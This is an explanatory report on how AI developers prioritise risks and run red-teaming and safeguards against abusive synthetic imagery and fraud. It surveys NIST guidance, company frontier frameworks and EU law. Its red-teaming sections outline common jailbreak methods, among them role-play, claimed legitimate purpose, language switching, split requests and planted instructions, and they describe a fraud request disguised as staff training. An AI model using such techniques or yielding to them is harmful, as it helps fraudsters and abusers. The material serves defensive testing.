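# How Generative AI Developers Prioritise and Sequence Red-Teaming and Safeguards Against Harmful Synthetic Content

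## Red-teaming, synthetic content and the choices developers face

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video on request. Developers, the organisations that build and release these systems, have to deal with people who will use them for fraud, harassment or sexual abuse, and with failures that nobody intended. Red-teaming and work on synthetic content both address these risks. Red-teaming is structured testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make an AI system behave harmfully. Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that algorithms, including AI, have generated or significantly altered. Work on it includes preventing the creation of abusive media and marking AI output so that people can recognise it later.

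A safeguard is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Many safeguards are classifiers, models that sort prompts or outputs into categories such as allowed and disallowed. Provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how it has changed since. The definition of synthetic content is broad enough to include a holiday photograph with a brightened sky, and *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a technical overview from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that much of this content is harmless. A developer therefore has to work out which synthetic content is dangerous, to whom, and at what point someone could intervene.

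### Two requests from start to finish

NIST divides the life of synthetic content into creation, publication and consumption. Developers have the most control over creation, which itself has several steps. Two example requests illustrate these steps. In one, a user of an image tool uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a version without clothes. In the other, a user of a chat assistant asks for an email that appears to come from a bank's fraud department and urges the customer to confirm account details.

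Developers can begin to guard against harmful synthetic content when they gather training data, which consists of captioned pictures for an image model and documents for a text model. They can use a classifier to remove abusive material, or avoid collecting from websites known to host it. This helps, but some material gets through. NIST notes that LAION-5B, a widely used set of image and text pairs, still contained some child sexual abuse material (CSAM) after attempts to remove explicit and harmful content. Even a clean dataset would not be enough, because image models can combine things they learned separately. A model that has seen a person only in ordinary clothes, and has seen nude adults elsewhere, may be able to generate a nude image of that person. Filtering helps even less with the fake bank email, because genuine bank emails are unremarkable documents and the developer wants the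 model to know what they look like.

After the main training run, a developer can train a chat model further so that it answers certain requests with a written refusal instead of the requested text. A plain image generator returns only pictures, so developers rely more on the checks around it.

The prompt check is the earliest of those. The simplest version is a block list of keywords, and terms for undressing people are an obvious entry for any product that accepts uploaded photographs. Users get round such lists by breaking up words with extra characters or by describing something that looks like the forbidden thing. A classifier can assess the whole prompt and the uploaded image, but some of what matters is in neither. Consent is the clearest example. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is intimate imagery of a real person who did not agree to it, and a photograph does not show whether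 the person agreed. Similarly, a fraudster and a company that trains its staff to spot fraud might ask for the bank email in exactly the same words.

If the request passes, the model generates an output, which an output check can then examine. This can catch a harmful picture whose prompt looked innocent. NIST found little public information about how developers train their output classifiers or what those classifiers block. Text is harder to check in practice because a chat assistant usually displays its answer as it writes. The developer must either check the text in pieces or make the user wait.

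The developer can then mark the output. Signed metadata is a cryptographic record, attached to the file, that states its origin. A watermark is a pattern in the content that a matching detector can find, and some methods add it during generation rather than afterwards. An image can have both. Text is harder to mark because a user who pastes a generated email into a mail program leaves any attached record behind, and only a pattern in the choice of words could stay with the text.

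The developer loses most of its control at publication. When the user posts the picture, the platform may check it against a shared database of hashes, short digital fingerprints of images that reviewers have already confirmed as abusive. A new picture will have no match. The email goes to its victim, perhaps through a spam filter. At the consumption stage, someone looks at the content, with or without a label, and decides how to interpret it.

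All of this assumes a hosted service, where every request passes through the developer's computers. When a developer publishes a model for others to run, users can easily remove the prompt and output checks, leaving only the changes the developer made to the data and the model before release.

### Finding, preventing and marking

The safeguards along this path and their tests serve three purposes that people often confuse: finding failures, preventing harmful outputs, and making outputs recognisable as AI-made.

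Red-teaming can find failures, but according to NIST, testing cannot by itself change how a model behaves. Someone has to alter the training data or another part of the system. If a red team discovers forty phrasings that get past an image tool's prompt check, the developer has learned something valuable, but people whose photographs could be misused are no safer until someone changes the check. A developer that pays for testers therefore also needs engineers who are free to act on the findings.

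Marking can also work when prevention fails. Suppose every check fails and the image tool returns the intimate picture of the colleague, but nobody can remove the watermark, every platform detects it, and everyone who sees the picture also sees a label calling it AI-generated. People at work are still passing around a sexual image with the colleague's face on it. NIST says victims of such images suffer harm and humiliation whether or not the image has a label, and it found little research on whether labels reduce the harm at all.

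The mark could still help the colleague refute a claim that the picture is real. With CSAM, it could help investigators tell generated images from photographs of a child who needs rescuing. But an offender could also add an AI mark to a genuine abuse photograph in the hope that investigators will set it aside.

Conversely, a filter for abusive imagery will correctly allow a photorealistic picture of a flood that never happened, because it contains no nudity, violence or identifiable person. Any harm the picture does comes from people mistaking it for a news photograph. Better abuse filters would not prevent this, but a mark that survives reposting could help a good deal. A high score on one aim is therefore poor evidence about the others. If a developer's watermark detector is right 99 per cent of the time, that figure measures how well it recognises the developer's own output, not how often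 the product makes intimate images of real people.

### How the two kinds of work came to be grouped

Red-teaming a chatbot and watermarking an image require different skills, and there is no strong technical reason to treat them as one subject. They are grouped together in large part because of Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, which US President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order's single section on AI safety and security assigns work on both (Federal Register, 2023).

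The order gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines to help developers carry out red-teaming, aimed mainly at developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by making biological weapons easier to obtain. Their developers also had to report red-team results to the government. The order defines AI red-teaming as any organised testing for "flaws and vulnerabilities", which is somewhat broader than testing for harmful behaviour, since a flaw may be only a limitation.

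The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 240 days to report on existing standards, tools and methods for authenticating content, labelling it (for example with watermarks), detecting synthetic content, preventing generative AI from producing CSAM or NCII, and testing the software used for these purposes. It combined prevention and labelling in one assignment on synthetic content, which may be one reason people still treat them as one job.

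NIST responded with a series of documents. On 26 July 2024, it issued draft guidance on managing the misuse of dual-use models and released Dioptra, a free software package for testing AI against adversarial attacks, according to *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The same release included the final version of a risk-management profile for generative AI, which lists 12 risks and just over 200 actions that developers could take. The assigned report on synthetic content, NIST AI 100-4, took longer. The law firm Baker McKenzie dates its announcement to 20 November 2024 and describes the report as the first synthetic-content guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST.

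NIST AI 100-4 surveys technical methods for recording provenance, detecting synthetic content and testing both. A separate chapter on CSAM and NCII covers measures from training data to hashing. It also briefly discusses red-teaming for abusive imagery, so red-teaming and synthetic content safeguards overlap there. Education, regulation and market incentives are largely outside the report's scope. NIST warned that researchers had not yet fully examined how well many of the techniques work, and that none of them is a complete solution alone.

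The order behind the report lasted less than fifteen months. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and later confirmed this in a letter to Congress, printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). On 23 January he signed another order, which, according to NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, directed a review of actions taken under the revoked one. The revocation ended the instruction to write guidance but did not by itself withdraw what NIST had already published. In May 2025 the agency's catalogue entry for the report, which credits Chandra, Dunietz and Roberts (2024), still showed no withdrawal notice.

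Revocation had little effect on companies' obligations, because NIST (2024) had only encouraged them to use its guidelines. The larger change is in who is responsible for the subject. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary re-established the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for the centre, which included the adoption of American AI, its secure deployment and competition with China, but not synthetic content. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did mention NIST in connection with synthetic media, but for the narrower problem of fake evidence in the legal system. A September 2026 order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains, and the centre has since changed its name again. Its recent notices, which NIST lists, deal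 with model evaluations and incident response, and none is an update to NIST AI 100-4.

The report is a two-year-old voluntary reference, no longer backed by an order. It remains a sound guide to what the methods are and where they apply, but developers need newer evidence of how well they work.

### What runs short

No developer can put every safeguard at every step and test each one thoroughly, because even rich companies have limited resources.

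Red-teaming needs specialist staff who can think like an attacker, and often people who know the harm itself, such as child-protection experts or fraud investigators. Classifiers need human reviewers to label examples, and the reviewers disagree about borderline cases. People still have to look at abusive images to label them accurately, which NIST says takes a toll on their mental health. The agency also thinks some smaller developers may be unable to afford red-teaming at all.

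Safeguards and automated red-teaming also need computing power, which the developer could use to train the next model or serve paying customers. A training-data filter has to process every item in the collection. Prompt and output classifiers use less of it per item, but they run on every request for as long as the product exists.

The time left before release limits how a developer can respond to a red-team finding. Adding a phrase to a block list may take an hour. Fixing a fault in the training data may require cleaning the data and retraining the model, which can take weeks or months if the model is large. If a red team reports a serious problem a few days before launch, the developer can make only quick fixes unless it postpones the launch.

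The last resource is users' tolerance of wrongful refusals. Every classifier makes mistakes, and harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones, so even a small error rate affects many people. Suppose a hypothetical service receives ten million requests a day, of which one in a thousand is abusive. If its prompt classifier catches 95 per cent of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it will stop 9,500 abusive requests and refuse 99,900 harmless ones, more than ten for every correct refusal. The developer can raise the score at which the classifier blocks a request, which reduces wrongful refusals but lets more abuse through.

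Separate teams can use up this tolerance without noticing. If one team adds a prompt check that wrongly stops 1 per cent of harmless requests, and another adds an output check with the same error rate, each rate may look acceptable alone. But if the two checks err on different requests, the service wrongly refuses about 2 per cent of harmless requests.

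## How developers decide which risks come first

Developers have too few specialists, too little computing power and too little time before launch to address every risk, so they have to rank risks before deciding what to test or build. Most rankings combine some of six factors: how severe the harm is, how likely it is, how many people it could reach, whether anyone can undo it, how much the system adds to what people can already do, and what the law requires. Three useful test cases are the undressed photograph of a colleague, the fake bank email, and a request to a chat model for help making a biological weapon.

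Severity is the damage that one occurrence does, and different kinds of damage are hard to compare. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports expert ratings of AI risks on a single scale for ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. The scale's "substantial" level covers 1 to 99 casualties and losses of $1 million to $100 million. The colleague's picture would rate very low on either measure, although it may be one of the worst things that ever happens to the colleague.

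A developer can estimate the likelihood of fraud from its own records of blocked prompts, banned accounts and complaints. It has no such records for AI-assisted biological attacks, so it tests what the model can do and treats a high score as a warning. Test scores are weaker evidence of likelihood than these records. A model that can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure makes an attack more likely, but nobody knows by how much, because that also depends on how many people want to carry one out and can get the materials.

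The number of people exposed depends on the product as well as the model. An undressing feature in a popular app endangers anyone whose photograph is online, including people who have never heard of it. The model behind that feature endangers far fewer people in a closed trial with 200 designers.

Developers have to act earlier when a harm cannot be reversed. A bank may refund a customer who lost money to a fake email, so a developer can release the model, watch for fraud and correct its mistakes. Nobody can recall an intimate picture once people have saved copies, or a pathogen once it has spread, so safeguards against these harms have to work before the harm happens.

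A developer also has to ask how much its system adds to existing risks. People wrote fraudulent emails long before chat models existed, but the models let them write more, faster and more fluently. How much a model adds depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its threshold for novel weapons, uses the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date keeps risk from building up unnoticed over a series of releases that each add little to the one before. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

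Legal duty works differently from the other inputs, because a law can make a safeguard compulsory however the rest of the ranking comes out.

### Expected loss

The usual way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them:

expected loss = probability × harm

If a risk has several possible outcomes, the developer repeats the calculation for each one and adds the results. According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, advises ranking risks this way and then dividing effort in proportion.

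Suppose a chat model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone cause a disaster that costs $100 billion. The same model also helps fraudsters complete 20,000 scams a year that cost victims an average of $500 each. The expected loss is $10 million a year in both cases.

Treating the two risks alike would still be a mistake. Scams are common enough to count, so if a new classifier stops nine in ten of them, the loss falls to about $1 million and the developer can see the drop within weeks. The disaster almost certainly won't happen in any given year, whether or not the safeguards work, so the developer can't judge them by its absence. Its probability is also a guess, and if the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $100 million.

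The same classifier is also less effective against the disaster, because someone planning an attack may need only one good answer, whereas a fraudster needs a steady supply of emails. If the classifier stops nine in ten independent attempts, a person who tries 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Against such attacks, the developer therefore needs strict tests before release, limits on who gets access and a way to spot people who keep trying. For fraud, it can rely more on measuring and adjusting after release.

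### What 272 experts ranked highest

The study by Saeri and colleagues is the largest recent attempt to quantify these inputs. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

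The study covered 24 risks. For each risk in their own field, experts estimated the probability of five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. They did this for a business-as-usual scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and a pragmatic mitigations scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to address them. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy.

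These were the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

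Pragmatic mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell to 12 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe stayed at 5 per cent or higher for every risk.

The order of the top five means little, since only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. The average also hides differences in expected loss because it treats the steps between levels as equal. The minimum financial losses for the upper levels rise at least a hundredfold at each step, from $1 million to $100 million to $100 billion. Dangerous capabilities and false information have almost the same average, but experts thought dangerous capabilities much more likely to end in catastrophe, so their expected loss in dollars would probably be much higher.

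False information ranked fifth, but that category covers AI systems that mislead people inadvertently, such as a chatbot that invents medical advice, so its rank is weak evidence about deepfakes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts deliberate disinformation campaigns in a separate category, and puts impersonation and humiliating or sexual imagery under "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". That category, which covers both the colleague's picture and the bank email, did not reach the top five, and the study gives no separate figure for NCII.

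The survey's probabilities should also be treated with caution. The experts know the subject but have no track record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. About 79 per cent of the experts came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but these were for far worse events, and one used a threshold of 800 million deaths.

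For a developer, a bigger limitation is that nobody asked the experts which safeguards work or what they cost. It may make sense for a developer to spend less on a severe risk it can barely reduce than on a moderate one it can fix cheaply. The study is more useful for checking whether a developer has overlooked a whole category of risk than for deciding what its engineers should work on next.

### Capability thresholds at three companies

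Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have decided part of their risk ranking in advance. Each has published a framework that names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and links safeguards to those thresholds.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must involve thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be "net new", meaning people could not have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

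Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. A model reaches Critical if it makes a new kind of threat possible, for example by enabling an expert to develop something comparable to the most dangerous known pathogens. OpenAI must then also have safeguards in place during development, and must halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

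OpenAI first applied the Critical label on 1 September 2026. According to its *Path to Astra*, the Astra model, given suitable tools and access, can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. Two weeks earlier, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in one stage of training OpenAI's latest models. The company also put its largest planned training run of that type on hold. It cited early evidence about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI plans to revise its April 2025 framework.

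Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Its thresholds cover AI that helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and AI that replaces the rare experts needed to make novel ones. They also cover AI with enough access and autonomy to sabotage high-stakes work, and AI that automates research. For known weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain classifiers, access controls, red-teaming, security measures and rewards for outsiders who report ways to get around its safeguards.

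Anthropic's thresholds used to bind it more tightly. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which are stricter and which it does not promise to follow alone. The company argues that if one careful developer pauses, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which is a much weaker assurance than a duty to pause.

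Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could enable severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) says it addresses risks in proportion to their severity and starts work on safeguards before a model reaches a level. It also prepares mitigation plans for when a model reaches one, and its assessments include an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. The latest version of its Frontier Safety Framework listed on the company's *Frontier safety* page is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, which adds Tracked Capability Levels in certain areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the addition but criticised the framework's continued reliance on the company's own judgement.

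### Where deepfakes, intimate imagery and fraud fit

Most harmful synthetic content falls outside these thresholds. Anthropic addresses harms below the catastrophic level through its Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may not do, and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns it to the company's rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind is a partial exception. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a third-party summary of the previous version, lists harmful manipulation that causes large-scale harm among the tracked areas, which could include a mass deepfake campaign but not a fake picture of one colleague.

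The faked picture of the colleague comes close to meeting OpenAI's criteria. The route to harm is obvious, and a red team can measure how often an image tool complies with requests for such pictures. The harm is immediate and irreversible. It is also arguably net new, because skilled photo editors could fake such pictures in 2021, but not in seconds and at almost no cost. The picture fails on severity, because it harms one person and OpenAI's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

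A lower threshold would not necessarily capture harm spread across many small incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document written to comply with Californian and EU law, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Two million scams at $500 each would also cost $1 billion, but no single scam would come close to that threshold. The document does include harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

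Companies may still address such harms. OpenAI says its other safety work covers many risks below its severity bar, and a company could have more people working on fraud than on pathogens. But the rules for stopping a launch differ. A model that crosses a tracked threshold reaches a release gate, where the developer may release it only under stated conditions. Usage policies prohibit certain uses, but they do not normally state how many intimate images a red team may obtain before the developer has to postpone the release.

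### How well the frameworks rank risks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, which means much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does.

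Risk modelling means working out step by step how a capability could lead to harm. It is part of the assessment's risk identification score, which had a median of 16 per cent. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified, because they concentrate on a fixed list of risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks.

To rank severe and probable risks consistently, a company also has to state how much risk it will accept, as both a probability and a level of harm. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on this. OpenAI's framework, for example, gives figures for severe harm but no maximum acceptable probability, and requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An outsider cannot calculate an expected loss from that, or tell whether the company has become more tolerant of risk.

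The scores are low, but the standard is demanding. The benchmark comes from a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was also one of the scorers. The team assessed written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks, so the exact scores are out of date. The missing probabilities are harder to dismiss, because anyone can check the text for them.

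### Priorities fixed by law

The EU has now made one decision for developers. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate CSAM or NCII. The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the EU's AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It covers selling such systems, putting them into service and using them, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

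The ban covers more than apps that advertise undressing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement says it applies to images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities without consent. Providers, the EU's term for developers, may not place a system that can produce such material on the market unless it has adequate technical safeguards. A general image editor that accepts uploaded photographs therefore needs these safeguards, and its developer needs evidence that they work. The announcement does not define "adequate". Until regulators or courts do, a developer would be wise to keep its red-team results and a record of what it fixed.

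The grace period for marking the output of older systems ended on the same date, which Lynx Legal's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists as the deadline for complying with the watermarking requirement. Providers must make AI-generated content recognisable to machines, and a separate EU code sets out technical measures for doing so.

The AI Act's 2024 text caps fines at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, and at €15 million or 3 per cent for breaches of the marking duty. The higher figure applies, except for small and medium-sized companies, which face the lower one. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face up to €700 million for a prohibited system and €300 million for unmarked output. An undressing app with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000, so the fines are a greater threat to large general-purpose developers than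 to the small firms that specialise in this abuse.

Lawmakers also set their own priorities in the amendments. They postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports, but gave companies only about four months to comply with the ban.

Legal penalties are not proportional to expected loss. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, and according to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A large developer could therefore face a far higher fine in Europe for an inadequately protected image editor than in California for breaking its own rules on biological weapons. The fake bank email falls under neither the ban nor the frameworks, so developers have more freedom to decide how much to do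 about fraud.

### Catastrophic harms or present ones

People who want developers to put catastrophic risks first can cite timing as well as scale. A developer can learn from a bad week of scams, but it may not get a second chance after a pandemic, and the necessary safeguards take time to build and test. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Less than 17 months later, it designated Astra as Critical, so a company that had waited for evidence of harm before starting work on safeguards would have been too late.

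Another consideration is who else can help prevent the harm. Banks, email providers and the police all help stop fraud, but if a model explains how to make a weapon, there may be nobody who can prevent the damage afterwards. Saeri and colleagues similarly argue that, for the most severe risks, action by users or by companies that build on a model would come too late or be too small.

One argument for prioritising present harms is that developers can count the victims and see in the figures when a safeguard fails. Estimates of catastrophic risk vary enormously, and in an expected-loss calculation a large enough hypothetical disaster will outweigh any number of real victims, even when its probability is little more than a guess. Severity thresholds such as OpenAI's also exclude, by definition, harms that happen to one person at a time. The people shown in harmful synthetic images did not choose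 the product and cannot fix it. In the Delphi study, experts rated affected members of the public among the most vulnerable to AI risks and gave developers of general-purpose models much of the responsibility for addressing those risks.

The disagreement is partly about how far to trust probabilities that nobody can check, and partly about whether the two kinds of work compete for resources. They need different experts, since a virologist is of little use in testing an image editor and a child-protection specialist cannot assess advice about pathogens. But both need engineers to build classifiers, computing power to run them and time before launch to fix the problems testers find.

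The case for addressing catastrophic risks first is stronger, and the record of Astra supports it. But it does not justify leaving present harms without their own release gate. Testing whether an image editor will undress people in photographs takes less work than assessing how much a model could help someone develop weapons, and the results are much easier to interpret. A developer that can delay a launch over a biology test can also delay one if its image editor fails this test.

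## How red-teaming is carried out

After ranking risks to decide what to test for, a developer has to turn a broad category such as fraud into specific attempts to misuse a specific system, with results that an engineer can act on. The fake bank email is a convenient example because the harm is easy to recognise and testers can work on it without seeing anything distressing. Suppose a developer is about to release a new version of its chat assistant and wants to know how much it would help a fraudster.

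### One exercise from start to finish

The developer has to choose which version to test. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes four options. An early model without safeguards shows what the model itself can do, but it is awkward to use and may understate the abilities of the finished one. A model with partial safeguards lets testers check its trained refusals. A near-final version also has the checks around the model, but may lack the monitoring and account bans of the released product. The released product has all the safeguards, but the public is already using it. The near-final version is the best choice for testing the bank email, because the model can clearly write a convincing one and testers need to find out whether the safeguards stop it.

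The developer also needs a threat model, a statement of who might attack, by what route and to cause which harm. Microsoft's AI red team breaks this into five parts, which Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, call an ontology. The bank email would fit it like this:

| Part | Meaning | Bank email example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | The assistant with its prompt and output checks |
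| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A fraudster with an ordinary account and no technical training |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods and the exact steps | Passing the request off as material for staff training |
| Weakness | The fault that lets the attack succeed | The prompt check accepts any claim of a training purpose |
| Impact | The resulting harm | Bank customers reveal their account details and lose money |

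Microsoft's testers start with the impact and work backwards, because a clever attack that causes no real harm is not worth much of their time. Their ontology also covers actors who are not malicious, such as a user in distress who gets a dangerous reply from a chatbot.

The exercise needs people who know fraud as well as people who know how to get past filters. A bank investigator can spot details that would fool a customer and that a security specialist might miss. The developer gives the testers instructions and access to the system. API access lets them make hundreds of attempts in a row, while the ordinary product shows them what a fraudster would see. Ahmad and colleagues ask testers to record each prompt and output, the type of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for it, so that engineers can use the results later.

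Most attempts to get past a model's safeguards use one of a few methods. A tester may claim a legitimate purpose, give the model a role to play, switch to another language or a code, or split a request into pieces that each look harmless. Some attacks build up over a conversation. Others place instructions in a document or image that the system will process, so the attacker doesn't have to be the user. Mathematical attacks use a model's internal calculations to find inputs that defeat its safeguards. These usually need full access to the model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often work just as well.

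Testers have to try the same prompt many times because a model can answer it differently each time. If a certain phrasing produces a fake email 4 per cent of the time, a single attempt will probably miss the problem, but 50 attempts have an 87 per cent chance of exposing it.

Someone then has to decide which outputs count as failures. A polished email clearly does, but a refusal followed by a description of what such emails usually contain is harder to classify. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), a study of Anthropic's safeguards against weapons-related requests, language models write a list of criteria for each test question and check the answers against it. An answer counts as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria as one from a model without safeguards. Microsoft's team found that language models are adequate judges of simple matters, such as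 whether a reply contains hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, so the team asks human experts in those fields.

The next step is to rate how serious each finding is. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The sum of these scores determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may then raise the level but not lower it.

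Anthropic designed the scale for hacking, not ordinary fraud, so the bank email would fit it badly. Other chatbots can already write such emails, so a jailbreak might give a fraudster nothing new. Under the draft rules, a jailbreak that scores zero on that point is placed at the lowest level without further scoring. A developer rating fraud findings would also want to consider how many emails the technique can produce and how many people they could reach.

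After engineers make a fix, testers repeat the attempts that worked and try variations, in case the fix blocks only the exact wording in the report. They should also send harmless requests, such as one for a bank's genuine warning to its customers, to see whether the fix blocks those too. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on Astra, the model it had designated as Critical for cybersecurity, and then used its newest automated attackers to check the improvements.

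### Microsoft's experience with 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, from bare models to assistants that read a user's email. The team only identifies risks. Product teams have to fix them and receive the resources to do so.

Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from their red-teaming work. Testers should begin with what a system can do and where people will use it. They do not need to try encoded messages on a small model that cannot decode them, and any given model is more dangerous when summarising patient records than when helping someone write fiction. Attackers do not need advanced mathematics to break a system. Red-teaming differs from benchmarking because a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that covers only harms already defined. Automation helps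 testers test more widely, but people are still needed for specialist knowledge, cultural understanding and judging how a reply would affect someone in distress.

The remaining lessons are about harms and security. Harms such as bias and hateful content are common but hard to measure, because a bad output may not recur and people disagree about what is harmful. Language models make familiar security problems worse and add new ones. Securing them is never finished, so the realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. This aim suits fraud better than weapons, where one good answer may be enough to cause harm.

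One of the team's case studies tested an image generator for gender bias. The testers imitated an ordinary user and wrote prompts about people at work, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without mentioning anyone's gender. They generated 50 images from each prompt and labelled the people in them by hand. Testers can see this kind of bias only by comparing many outputs, because a single picture of a male boss and a female secretary is not a failure. The paper does not report the totals, so the case is more useful as an example of the method than as evidence about that generator.

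The whole account is similarly limited because Microsoft is describing its own work and gives no figures for how many findings the product teams fixed or how long the fixes took. Its practical advice is still credible, partly because some of it, such as the observation that most models are cheap to jailbreak, is unflattering to a company that sells AI products.

### In-house testers, outside experts and bounty hunters

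In-house specialists can start earliest. They know what the developer expects the model to do, and they can test material that the company cannot show to outsiders for legal or commercial reasons. They can also retest the model after each fix. But they tend to share the assumptions of the people who built the system, and few companies employ experts in fraud, medicine and the politics of every region.

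OpenAI recruits outsiders to fill those gaps, chosen to suit the system. For GPT-4, a text model, it prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misinformation and bias mattered more. Ahmad and colleagues also consider testers' languages, locations, ages and education. Internal staff usually set the initial priorities, and outside experts then narrow or widen them.

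These testers have found problems that a list of banned topics might not have included. They discovered that GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, sometimes imitated the user's voice when it replied, without being asked. Fraudsters could exploit that ability. With an earlier version of DALL-E, testers got past the ban on sexual images by describing things that look similar. OpenAI strengthened the safeguard before release.

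Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that external testing takes a lot of money and staff time and can distress the testers. Each additional tester could also leak a working jailbreak or gain a head start in their own research or business. External testers make the results more credible, but they are only partly independent because the developer chooses who takes part, what they can access and what it publishes.

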